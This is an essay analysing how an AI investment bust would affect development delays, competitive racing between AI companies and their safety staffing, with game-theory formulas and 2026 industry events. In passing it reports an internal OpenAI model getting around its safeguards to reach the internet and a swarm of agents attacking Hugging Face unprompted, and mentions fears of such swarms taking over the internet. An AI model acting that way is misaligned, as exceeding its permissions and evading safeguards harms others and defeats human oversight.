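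The value of a delay depends largely on what happens after it. If AI progress stopped completely from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, it could then catch up to its old trend, resume its old speed without catching up, or stay slower for good. (If spending stayed flat instead, losing two years of progress would take about three and a half years.) In the table, full catch-up means a year at triple speed, and slower growth means two-thirds of the old speed.

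| Path | Reaches the level due in early 2028 | Reaches the level due in early 2032 | Time between the levels due in early 2028 and early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stall | Early 2028 | Early 2032 | 24 months |
| Full catch-up | May 2029 | Early 2032 | 8 months |
| Permanent two-year shift | Early 2030 | Early 2034 | 24 months |
| Slower growth for good | Mid-2030 | Mid-2036 | 36 months |

With full catch-up, the systems due in 2032 would arrive no later. Researchers would get two extra years with the models of 2027 but lose 16 months with the stronger ones that follow, which is probably a bad trade. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that time is more useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers have more powerful models and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like.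 But if the dangerous systems were the ones due in early 2028, they would arrive 16 months later even with full catch-up.

A permanent shift gives everyone two more years without shortening the time spent with any generation of models, so it is a clear gain if safety work continues through the stall. Slower growth gives the most time, and the benefit keeps growing, but it also lengthens the time people spend with each generation of imperfect models, which is the $w$ in Gan's formula.

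In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Developers return with more compute, so they spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. This result assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If developers in a hurry also skip tests or misread warnings, the danger could rise faster than that, and a rapid catch-up could make things worse. I expect at least some of this to happen, because tests and reviews take time.

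### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, had interrupted progress while an important input kept improving, and progress had then sped up. He searched 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, looking at several hundred graphs.

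The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engines, especially jet engines for aircraft, kept improving. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Two years of very fast progress followed, but the record didn't quite return to its old trend before it stalled again. Hardly anyone had spent much money on it, so the delay may only mean that nobody had bothered to put a jet engine in a car.

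Nuclear power also fits the argument badly. Construction costs fell steadily in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules tightened. Advocates think looser rules could make plants about ten times cheaper, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that the 1960s trend would have produced. Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause.

A reader replying to *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed a counter-example. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleship building between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more during it. Heninger looked into the case and found signs of an overhang in the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other great power's. He also judged the data too unreliable to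 use. Another reader pointed out that the Americans built so many carriers because they were at war, which seems a sufficient explanation.

Other replies are stronger. One commenter on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* thought that nuclear power did have an overhang of unused reactor designs. If the rules were loosened, they expected the industry to grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and factories, then partly catch up. Another reader argued on AI Impacts that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. I think this is the best reason to believe AI could differ from other technologies, though compute would get cheaper more slowly if its biggest customers had stopped buying.

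Heninger suggested three reasons why bans rarely lead to a jump. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also dispels the excitement that attracts investors and researchers, and researchers are slower to return. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the input, so the input improves more slowly. The first reason doesn't apply to a bust, because there is no ban to lift. The other two apply at least as strongly, since a bust is a loss of excitement and AI companies are the main customers for AI chips.

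Heninger's study excluded a pause in the growth of optical cable capacity because the cause lay in the technology itself. Capacity stopped growing for a while because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, and it jumped back to its old trend when engineers had made all three. Demand for AI might fail for a similar reason. If customers stopped paying because models kept making the same mistakes, and someone then found a way to fix them, AI might return to its trend as cable capacity did.

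### What would limit a catch-up

Even with eager investors, a developer couldn't recover all the lost time. In the worked example, two years of flat spending set a developer back about 15 months. Roughly eight of those months come from missing compute, and the other seven from algorithms that nobody discovered because there were fewer experiments. To recover the eight months, the developer would need 3.7 times as much compute as it had. Doubling its share of the world's existing chips would quickly recover about four of them, but recovering the rest would require new chips.

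Factories can make only a limited number of chips at once, and new factories take years to build. The post against the overhang argument cited the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom and would be more cautious in a slump. A commenter replied that physical limits on how fast anyone can build might explain the shortage, and that demand for running existing models would continue. Either explanation for the shortage makes a sudden catch-up harder. After a short bust, however, much of the capacity would remain because Nvidia has already committed to buying so much of it.

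Unused AI chips also lose value quickly. The networks left over from the telecoms crash could still carry traffic years later, but a developer returning after four or five years would probably prefer new chips, because old ones use more electricity for the same work.

A lack of electricity and buildings could also slow a recovery. After the midterm elections, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Local opposition to data centres could continue even after share prices recovered.

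The effect on staff is harder to predict. Researchers who left the field for good would take years to replace, and developers would lose practice as well as people. Stein-Perlman notes that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. He adds that AI progress brings in revenue and talent that produce more progress, so a developer that stops loses that revenue and talent too. Yet if Google hired the best people from its failed rivals, the industry would keep much of its expertise. Another commenter on the post against the overhang argument thought a pause would deter many people from entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and people expected it to continue.

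After a short funding squeeze, I expect developers to regain perhaps a third of the lost time within a year or two, an outcome between full catch-up and a permanent shift. A demand failure lasting five years would scatter more people and could permanently slow growth. Neither prediction can be tested as of autumn 2026, because there has been no stall.

### How a bust differs from a deliberate pause

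A pause of the sort that some AI leaders discussed in September could target dangerous work, whereas in a bust companies cut whatever they can't afford. By Gan's formula, if developers pause at the start of his scenario and move their research compute to safety, each month removes about 18% of the danger ahead. Each month removes 8% if safety research merely continues as usual, and only about 4% if developers give all their compute to paying customers, which a company desperate for revenue might come close to doing. Even the 4% assumes that half of normal safety research needs no compute of its own and that the people doing it keep their jobs.

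A bust also comes without verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes what a verified pause would involve, based on a plan by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters. Without such checks, a government could see that a rival country's AI companies had lost their investors, but not whether that country's army or intelligence agencies had taken over the work.

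A bust ends when investors expect to make money again, whether or not anybody has solved a safety problem. Heninger describes a pause that ended with safety rules in place. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because some might create dangerous microbes. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on which experiments to forbid and how to do the others safely. They then resumed their work under rules that have since been loosened but are still stricter than those before the halt.

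A deliberate pause, unlike a bust, requires governments to agree, and each has a reason to cheat. In Gan's model, the incentive to cheat grows over time because compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would pull ahead sooner. A rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it resumed two years in. In his example, a voluntary agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Compute would grow more slowly in a bust. Gan doesn't model the combination, but his reasoning implies that a pause agreed during a bust could last longer than one agreed in a boom.

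A bust could also make a later pause harder to verify. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if chips spread so widely that nobody can be sure where large numbers of them are. A bust could speed up this spread if bankrupt neoclouds sold their chips to any buyer.

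## Would less money ease the race between AI companies?

AI companies could slow down without a treaty if racing stopped being worth the risk. Whether a bust would have that effect depends on why they race. The best-known model of such a race dates from 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

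A team can add at most 1 to its score by giving up all safety, so $\mu$ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Cutting corners rarely changes who wins if $\mu$ is 10, but almost entirely determines the winner if $\mu$ is close to zero.

The last variable is enmity, $e$, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. When $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

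In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

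$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en} \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

This holds when $\mu$ is less than $en$. Otherwise every team keeps full safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting $\mu = 1$ into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

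| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 teams, $e = 1$ | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for a real company, so the percentages are only useful for comparison. Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer in every column. But having fewer teams can make it riskier when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

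Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second-strongest team, and $s$ can't exceed 1. With $e = 0.5$, a leader that is 0.4 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead runs an 80% risk.

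### What a bust would change in the model

If a bust cut the number of teams from five to three and changed nothing else, the risk in the simplest case would fall from 60% to 33%. But the surviving teams might be more hostile to each other, and a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.83 would bring the risk back to 60%. A fall in $\mu$ from 1 to 0.6, which happens if the remaining teams are closer in ability, would do the same.

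AI developers know a lot about each other because they publish benchmark scores and sell their models to anyone, though they can hide unreleased ones. This probably puts them closest to the last column of the table, where which company fails matters more than how many do. A bust that bankrupted only the weakest developers would not change the leader's advantage over its nearest rival, so the leader would be no more careful.

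Alberto argued in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If so, OpenAI's failure would greatly widen Anthropic's lead, while a smaller developer's failure would hardly matter. A bust could also make the race closer, because Alphabet, which depends less on outside money, could catch up with a weakened leader.

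A bust would also change enmity. Armstrong and colleagues treat $e$ as fixed, but for a company the difference between winning and losing is largely financial. A funding squeeze raises $e$ because the rewards for winning are just as large, while a company that falls behind may be unable to raise the money to try again. In a demand failure, the rewards themselves shrink, so $e$ falls. The two kinds of bust could therefore have opposite effects on the race even if they bankrupted the same companies.

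### Where the model does not fit

The model assumes a single race with one winner, but real developers release new AI systems every few months. Repetition can make restraint worthwhile, because a company that breaks an understanding with its rivals should expect them to break it too in the next round. This deters only companies that expect to survive until then, so it may have little effect on one close to insolvency.

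In the model a team's capability is luck, but real developers also have to raise money between rounds. Investors and customers give more to whoever did well last time, and that money buys compute for the next attempt. If a single disappointing AI model really did stall OpenAI's revenue this autumn, falling slightly behind is expensive, and commercial enmity is already high.

The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Dario Amodei disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying at the front, Anthropic also draws others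 into a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

However much influence recruits have over AI companies in a boom, they would probably have less in a bust. Companies compete to please good recruits who have several offers, but applicants have less power to make demands after a round of layoffs.

### Racing while money was plentiful

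Some of the clearest evidence of race pressure in 2026 predates the autumn sell-off. Early in the year, developers moved business customers from flat fees to usage-based pricing, which raised most customers' bills. In response, some customers limited their employees' use of AI or switched to cheaper Chinese models. By the summer, developers were offering discounts of up to 75%, according to the online magazine Persuasion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly cutting prices to win customers before going public.

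Persuasion describes a price war between AI companies as a bet that the competition will be temporary and that the survivors will earn monopoly profits, as Google did in search. Developers had long been able to sell access below cost because investors covered the losses. A funding squeeze would take away that money, so the deepest discounts would probably end. Companies might then compete in ways they could still afford, such as releasing their next models sooner.

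During the boom, Anthropic also weakened its promises about pausing development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

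This is close to the rule $s = \Delta/e$, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Investors were still eager to fund AI in February, so competition was enough to weaken the pledge without a shortage of money. Under the new policy, a bust would make a pause more likely if it hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, and less likely if it brought the companies level.

Experts on AI risk take this pressure seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them each other's answers between rounds. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The experts rated its expected severity at 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated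 risks, dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

Those thresholds are very different, and the experts may be more worried than most because many of them volunteered and they rated only risks in their own fields. Their answers support the claim that competition is a serious cause of unsafe releases more strongly than they support any particular percentage.

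The chance of catastrophe from competition fell to 7% when the experts assumed that governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks, one of the largest falls for any risk. Saeri and colleagues couldn't tell whether the experts thought competition was unusually easy to control or whether the estimate fell so far because it started high. They also didn't ask what would happen if AI companies lost their funding. Even after losing investors, a developer that slowed down alone would bear all the disadvantages, while everyone would share the benefit.

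### The calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

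His plan had three steps:

- Each developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which doesn't require any company to slow down. Amodei said some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. He thought a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a company slowing down alone could not count on.

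Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave them free to keep racing in private. President Trump rejected the idea, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

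Investors responded on Monday 14 September. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, the chip-equipment maker ASML 6%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 13% (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026). But some of the biggest chip buyers rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, though Amazon was down 1.6% (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026).

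Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that hyperscalers could gain from slower progress. They could stop building data centres and keep earning from the ones they had, as Amazon did with its warehouses after the pandemic. Roytburg also noted that oil prices, bond yields and expectations of a rate rise were all rising that day. Those increases would help explain why shares fell, but they less easily explain why chipmakers and their customers moved in opposite directions.

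### Who has slowed down so far?

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November, but on the 30th it postponed this until at least January to improve safety and security. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

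The delay is having practical effects. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller experiments continue, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time.

Neither slowdown came from a lack of money. Anthropic's delay came only five days after the low point of the sell-off, but the company had just completed its share sale and could afford to wait. This fits the model, in which a larger lead results in more safety, better than it fits the idea that companies slow down when funds run out. However, the case covers only one company and six weeks.

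Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a frontier model to help improve future models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind all developers. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept if its rivals must accept it too.

### Would scarce money make a joint slowdown easier?

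A company that can't afford its next training run might lose little by promising not to start it. It might also have less reason to fear being overtaken, because its rivals are short of money too. It could earn more in the short run by using its training chips to serve paying customers.

A shortage of money could instead make each company more desperate for a lead. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an argument that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces that income. Suppose a model earns premium prices for five months before a rival overtakes it. If its developer alone delays the release by a month, it loses a fifth of that income. If the rival also waits a month, the developer still gets its five months, but later. A joint delay therefore costs much less than a solo one,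 but a company still has to pay for its data centres while it waits, which is hardest for one that can't borrow.

Scarce money would probably make a slowdown easier for the hyperscalers. Most of them now spend more than their operations bring in, and an agreement to slow down would let them spend less without fear of falling behind. But OpenAI has no advertising or cloud business of comparable size to fall back on. Switching chips from training to serving customers would not help it either unless it found more customers.

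Luria thinks either everybody slows down or nobody does. If he is right, the most desperate company determines whether the others slow down, and a funding squeeze would make at least one company more desperate. The analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and others to use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and Chinese developers have not agreed to slow down. During a squeeze, a strong company might also wait instead of signing a slowdown agreement, in the hope that a weaker rival would run out of money.

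A slowdown would also depend on companies being able to check on each other, and they have only partly kept the September promises. Zvi writes that developers have let evaluators in but not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies struggling to survive would have more reason to guard those secrets.

A price fall like this autumn's would probably do little to the race. A funding squeeze would more likely intensify it at first, especially among developers with no other business. It would ease the race only after some of them had failed or merged, and only if the survivors were not evenly matched. A demand failure would ease it most, because every company would have less to gain from winning. January will provide a small test. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security, and OpenAI will have to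 decide whether to wait as well or use the time to catch up.

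## Would companies cut their safety staff first?

Anthropic moved engineers into safety work less than two weeks after its record share sale. A developer that had just failed to raise money might move engineers out of safety work or dismiss them.

One reason to expect companies to cut safety staff early is that safety work may be slow to bring in revenue. A salesperson who signs up a corporate customer brings in money within months, while a researcher who works out how to tell that an AI model is deceiving its testers may bring in nothing for years. If the work ever prevents a disaster, most of the people it protects will be neither customers nor shareholders, and rivals can use any published results for free. Customers also can't easily tell when the work stops, because a model that went through half the usual tests looks much like any other until something goes wrong.

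Scarce money makes the wait more expensive. Suppose a project will produce a benefit $B$ after $T$ years, the company keeps a share $\phi$ of it, and money costs the company a rate $r$ per year. To the company, the project is now worth

$$V = \frac{\phi B}{(1+r)^T}$$

If a developer's cost of money rose from the 8.5% on Anthropic's riskier debt to the roughly 18% on CoreWeave's bonds in November, a project that pays off in five years would lose about a third of its value, while one that pays off next year would lose only 8%.

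But the same arithmetic applies to any slow research. A robotics project with a five-year wait also loses a third. The small $\phi$ explains why companies do too little safety work at any time, and a squeeze doesn't make $\phi$ smaller. So the formula supports only the narrower claim that a squeeze would hit long-term research, which includes much safety research.

### How much could a company save?

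Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises her column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

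A columnist made this tally without defining safety. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, gave a matching figure for OpenAI during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. But his 200 include people who build guardrails or write the specification for how models should behave, so the number doing research that might prove useful in five years must be much smaller.

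Firing all 373 safety staff would save very little. Even if they cost an average of $2 million a year each, which is a high guess, the total would be about $750 million, less than 2% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic alone spends on compute. A company in trouble might still cut safety staff, because managers often tell every department to shrink by the same amount, but the savings wouldn't rescue it.

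Companies would be more tempted to cut safety researchers' compute than their jobs. A researcher who keeps 100 chips busy all year, at an assumed $3 an hour each, uses about $2.6 million of compute, probably more than the researcher's pay. A company could rent those chips to customers instead, which would stop much of the research without reducing headcount.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

The nearest precedent is the wave of technology layoffs that followed the pandemic hiring boom. Those companies had few people working on the dangers of advanced AI, but they had trust-and-safety staff, who write and enforce rules against platform abuse. They also had small teams that advised on the ethics of AI and other products.

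| Company | Cut in the whole workforce | Reported cuts in safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About 80% | 30% of trust-and-safety staff, including 80% of the engineers; 52% of directly employed moderators |
| Meta | About 24% (21,000 jobs) | The whole Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people; over 100 posts in trust, integrity and responsibility |
| Microsoft | Under 5% (10,000 jobs) | The whole ethics and society team, by then seven people |
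| Google | About 6% (12,000 jobs) | About a third of Jigsaw, a unit that works on extremism and misinformation |

Twitter's safety figures are the most reliable, because Australia's eSafety Commissioner obtained them through a legal notice and published them in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. The other figures come from company announcements and press reports from the time.

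Twitter is the standard example of a company that made deep cuts to its safety teams. The cuts slowed its median response to user reports by 20% for tweets and 75% for direct messages. But the company didn't single these teams out. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had reduced the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a cut of about 80%, and safety engineers were cut at about the same rate. Trust-and-safety staff as a whole, including contractors, were cut less. After the first round of layoffs in November 2022, the department's head, Yoel Roth, said it had lost about 15% of its people, when the company had lost half.

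At Microsoft and Google, the safety teams in the table lost a much larger share of their staff than the workforce as a whole. But Google's Jigsaw is a small unit, separate from the people who police the company's products. Microsoft's ethics team had about 30 members until a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere, and the company cut the last seven a few months later. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules, and in May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, over a third of them full-time. Microsoft lost advisers who could question a product from outside the group that built it, but it continued its work on responsible AI.

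Percentages also mislead when teams are tiny, since closing a seven-person team is a 100% cut. Reporters notice when a company closes its ethics team but rarely write about layoffs of event planners. At Meta, the heaviest cuts fell on recruiters because the company planned to hire fewer people, as Mark Zuckerberg said at the time.

It's hard to attribute any of the four cases to money alone. Musk had bought Twitter with about $13 billion of debt, but he also disagreed with its moderation policies and let thousands of banned accounts return. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team two months before its first mass layoff. Meta, Microsoft and Google were all very profitable, so their layoffs show what companies cut when investors want lower spending. Companies that can't pay their bills could make quite different cuts. Still, in these cases, small teams of advisers were at more risk than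 the people who operated safeguards every day.

### Losses during the boom

OpenAI's Superalignment team wasn't secure even while investors were generous, which suggests that a shortage of money isn't the main threat to safety teams. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips although its allocation never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, also said when he resigned that it had struggled for compute.

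OpenAI could raise money easily, and it raised another $6.6 billion that October. But chips were scarce, and any chip the team used couldn't be used to train or run a product. A boom can also leave safety research short of resources, because it makes the other uses of chips so valuable.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. The promise covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023, which is a fixed quantity. If the company's compute tripled every year, that quantity would be less than 1% of the total after three years. A promised percentage of current compute would grow in a boom but, unlike a fixed quantity, would also shrink in a bust.

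OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, formed in 2024, and reassigned its members (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader became chief futurist, then left in July, the same week as the head of safety systems. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (智东西, 2026) reports that at least 11 senior people left between April and mid-July, while the company was closing or downgrading side projects to focus on revenue.

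At the end of July, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Apparently no one lost a job. The reported reason was to streamline the company before selling shares to the public, so the financial motive was to look efficient to investors.

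Other losses had little to do with money. OpenAI fired three safety researchers this autumn, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how they had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible to people. The three say their dismissal will make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to this claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

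Meta hired a group of specialists from the safety start-up Virtue AI in June and let them go about three months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said its safety work would continue (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"*). It probably didn't need to save a few salaries, since it raised the bottom of its spending range in October, even though its third-quarter capital expenditure of $34.9 billion exceeded its $32.8 billion of cash from operations (ABC Money, 2026, *Meta Infrastructure Head Santosh Janardhan to Depart in 2027*).

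Outside experts also lowered some companies' safety grades while money was plentiful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade companies on evidence gathered up to early June. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in about half a year and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's rose from D to D+. So a safety team that lost its chips during a bust might have lost them anyway. Only the extra losses can be blamed on the bust, so a count of closed teams would overstate its harm.

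### Safety work that pays

Some safety work earns money quickly. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained a small language model on people's ratings of its answers, using a method that alignment researchers had helped develop. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. Much of what turned language models into products came from this line of work, and any developer that dropped it would lose its customers.

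The incidents of 2026 gave companies another reason to keep safety staff. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused a significant number of workloads until they met stricter security rules. In August it said it was giving priority to safety and alignment workloads in the meantime. A developer in that position can't restart its most valuable training runs until its safeguards are fixed, so dismissing the people who fix them would delay the runs and reduce its revenue. Anthropic's recent transfers to safety and security are further evidence, since the number of people transferred is more than a quarter of the number Olson counted at all four companies in March.

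These pressures favour work that helps a company release its next model, such as securing a test environment. Research into whether a much more capable model could hide its aims mostly doesn't help with that, and it also has the longest wait in the formula above. If the Financial Times is right, the break-up of the Preparedness team came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so an alarming incident doesn't protect every kind of safety team, even in the short run. A company could keep its total safety headcount through a bust while moving nearly everyone from long-term research to security.

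### Do laws set a floor?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

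The Californian, New York and EU rules do not set a number of safety staff or a level of spending. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise that management will oversee the allocation of people, money and compute appropriate to the risks. This wording gives companies wide discretion over how much to allocate, and Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

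The laws require companies to complete certain tasks, and a few people can write a framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that five developers published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached, but some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. In a bust, legal duties would probably protect the staff who produce the required documents and tests more than they would protect researchers. A company that released fewer models would also have fewer tests to run.

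California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, perhaps the yearly cost of one researcher, while the EU can fine a general-purpose model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, twice the guessed cost of all 373 people in Olson's count. If such a company expected the EU to enforce its rules, cutting the staff needed to comply with them would be a bad bet.

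The American laws behind this floor may not last. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would void most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, including requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents.

### Who has lost jobs in late 2026?

The cuts reported in November fell mostly on projects far from safety. SpaceX's AI group, which now includes xAI, laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for generating images and video, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the staff into other groups. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that Altman has urged employees to drop "side quests" while the company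 reallocates compute and seeks new funding. One would expect these cuts if companies were dropping projects that earn too little or too late, regardless of whether they relate to safety.

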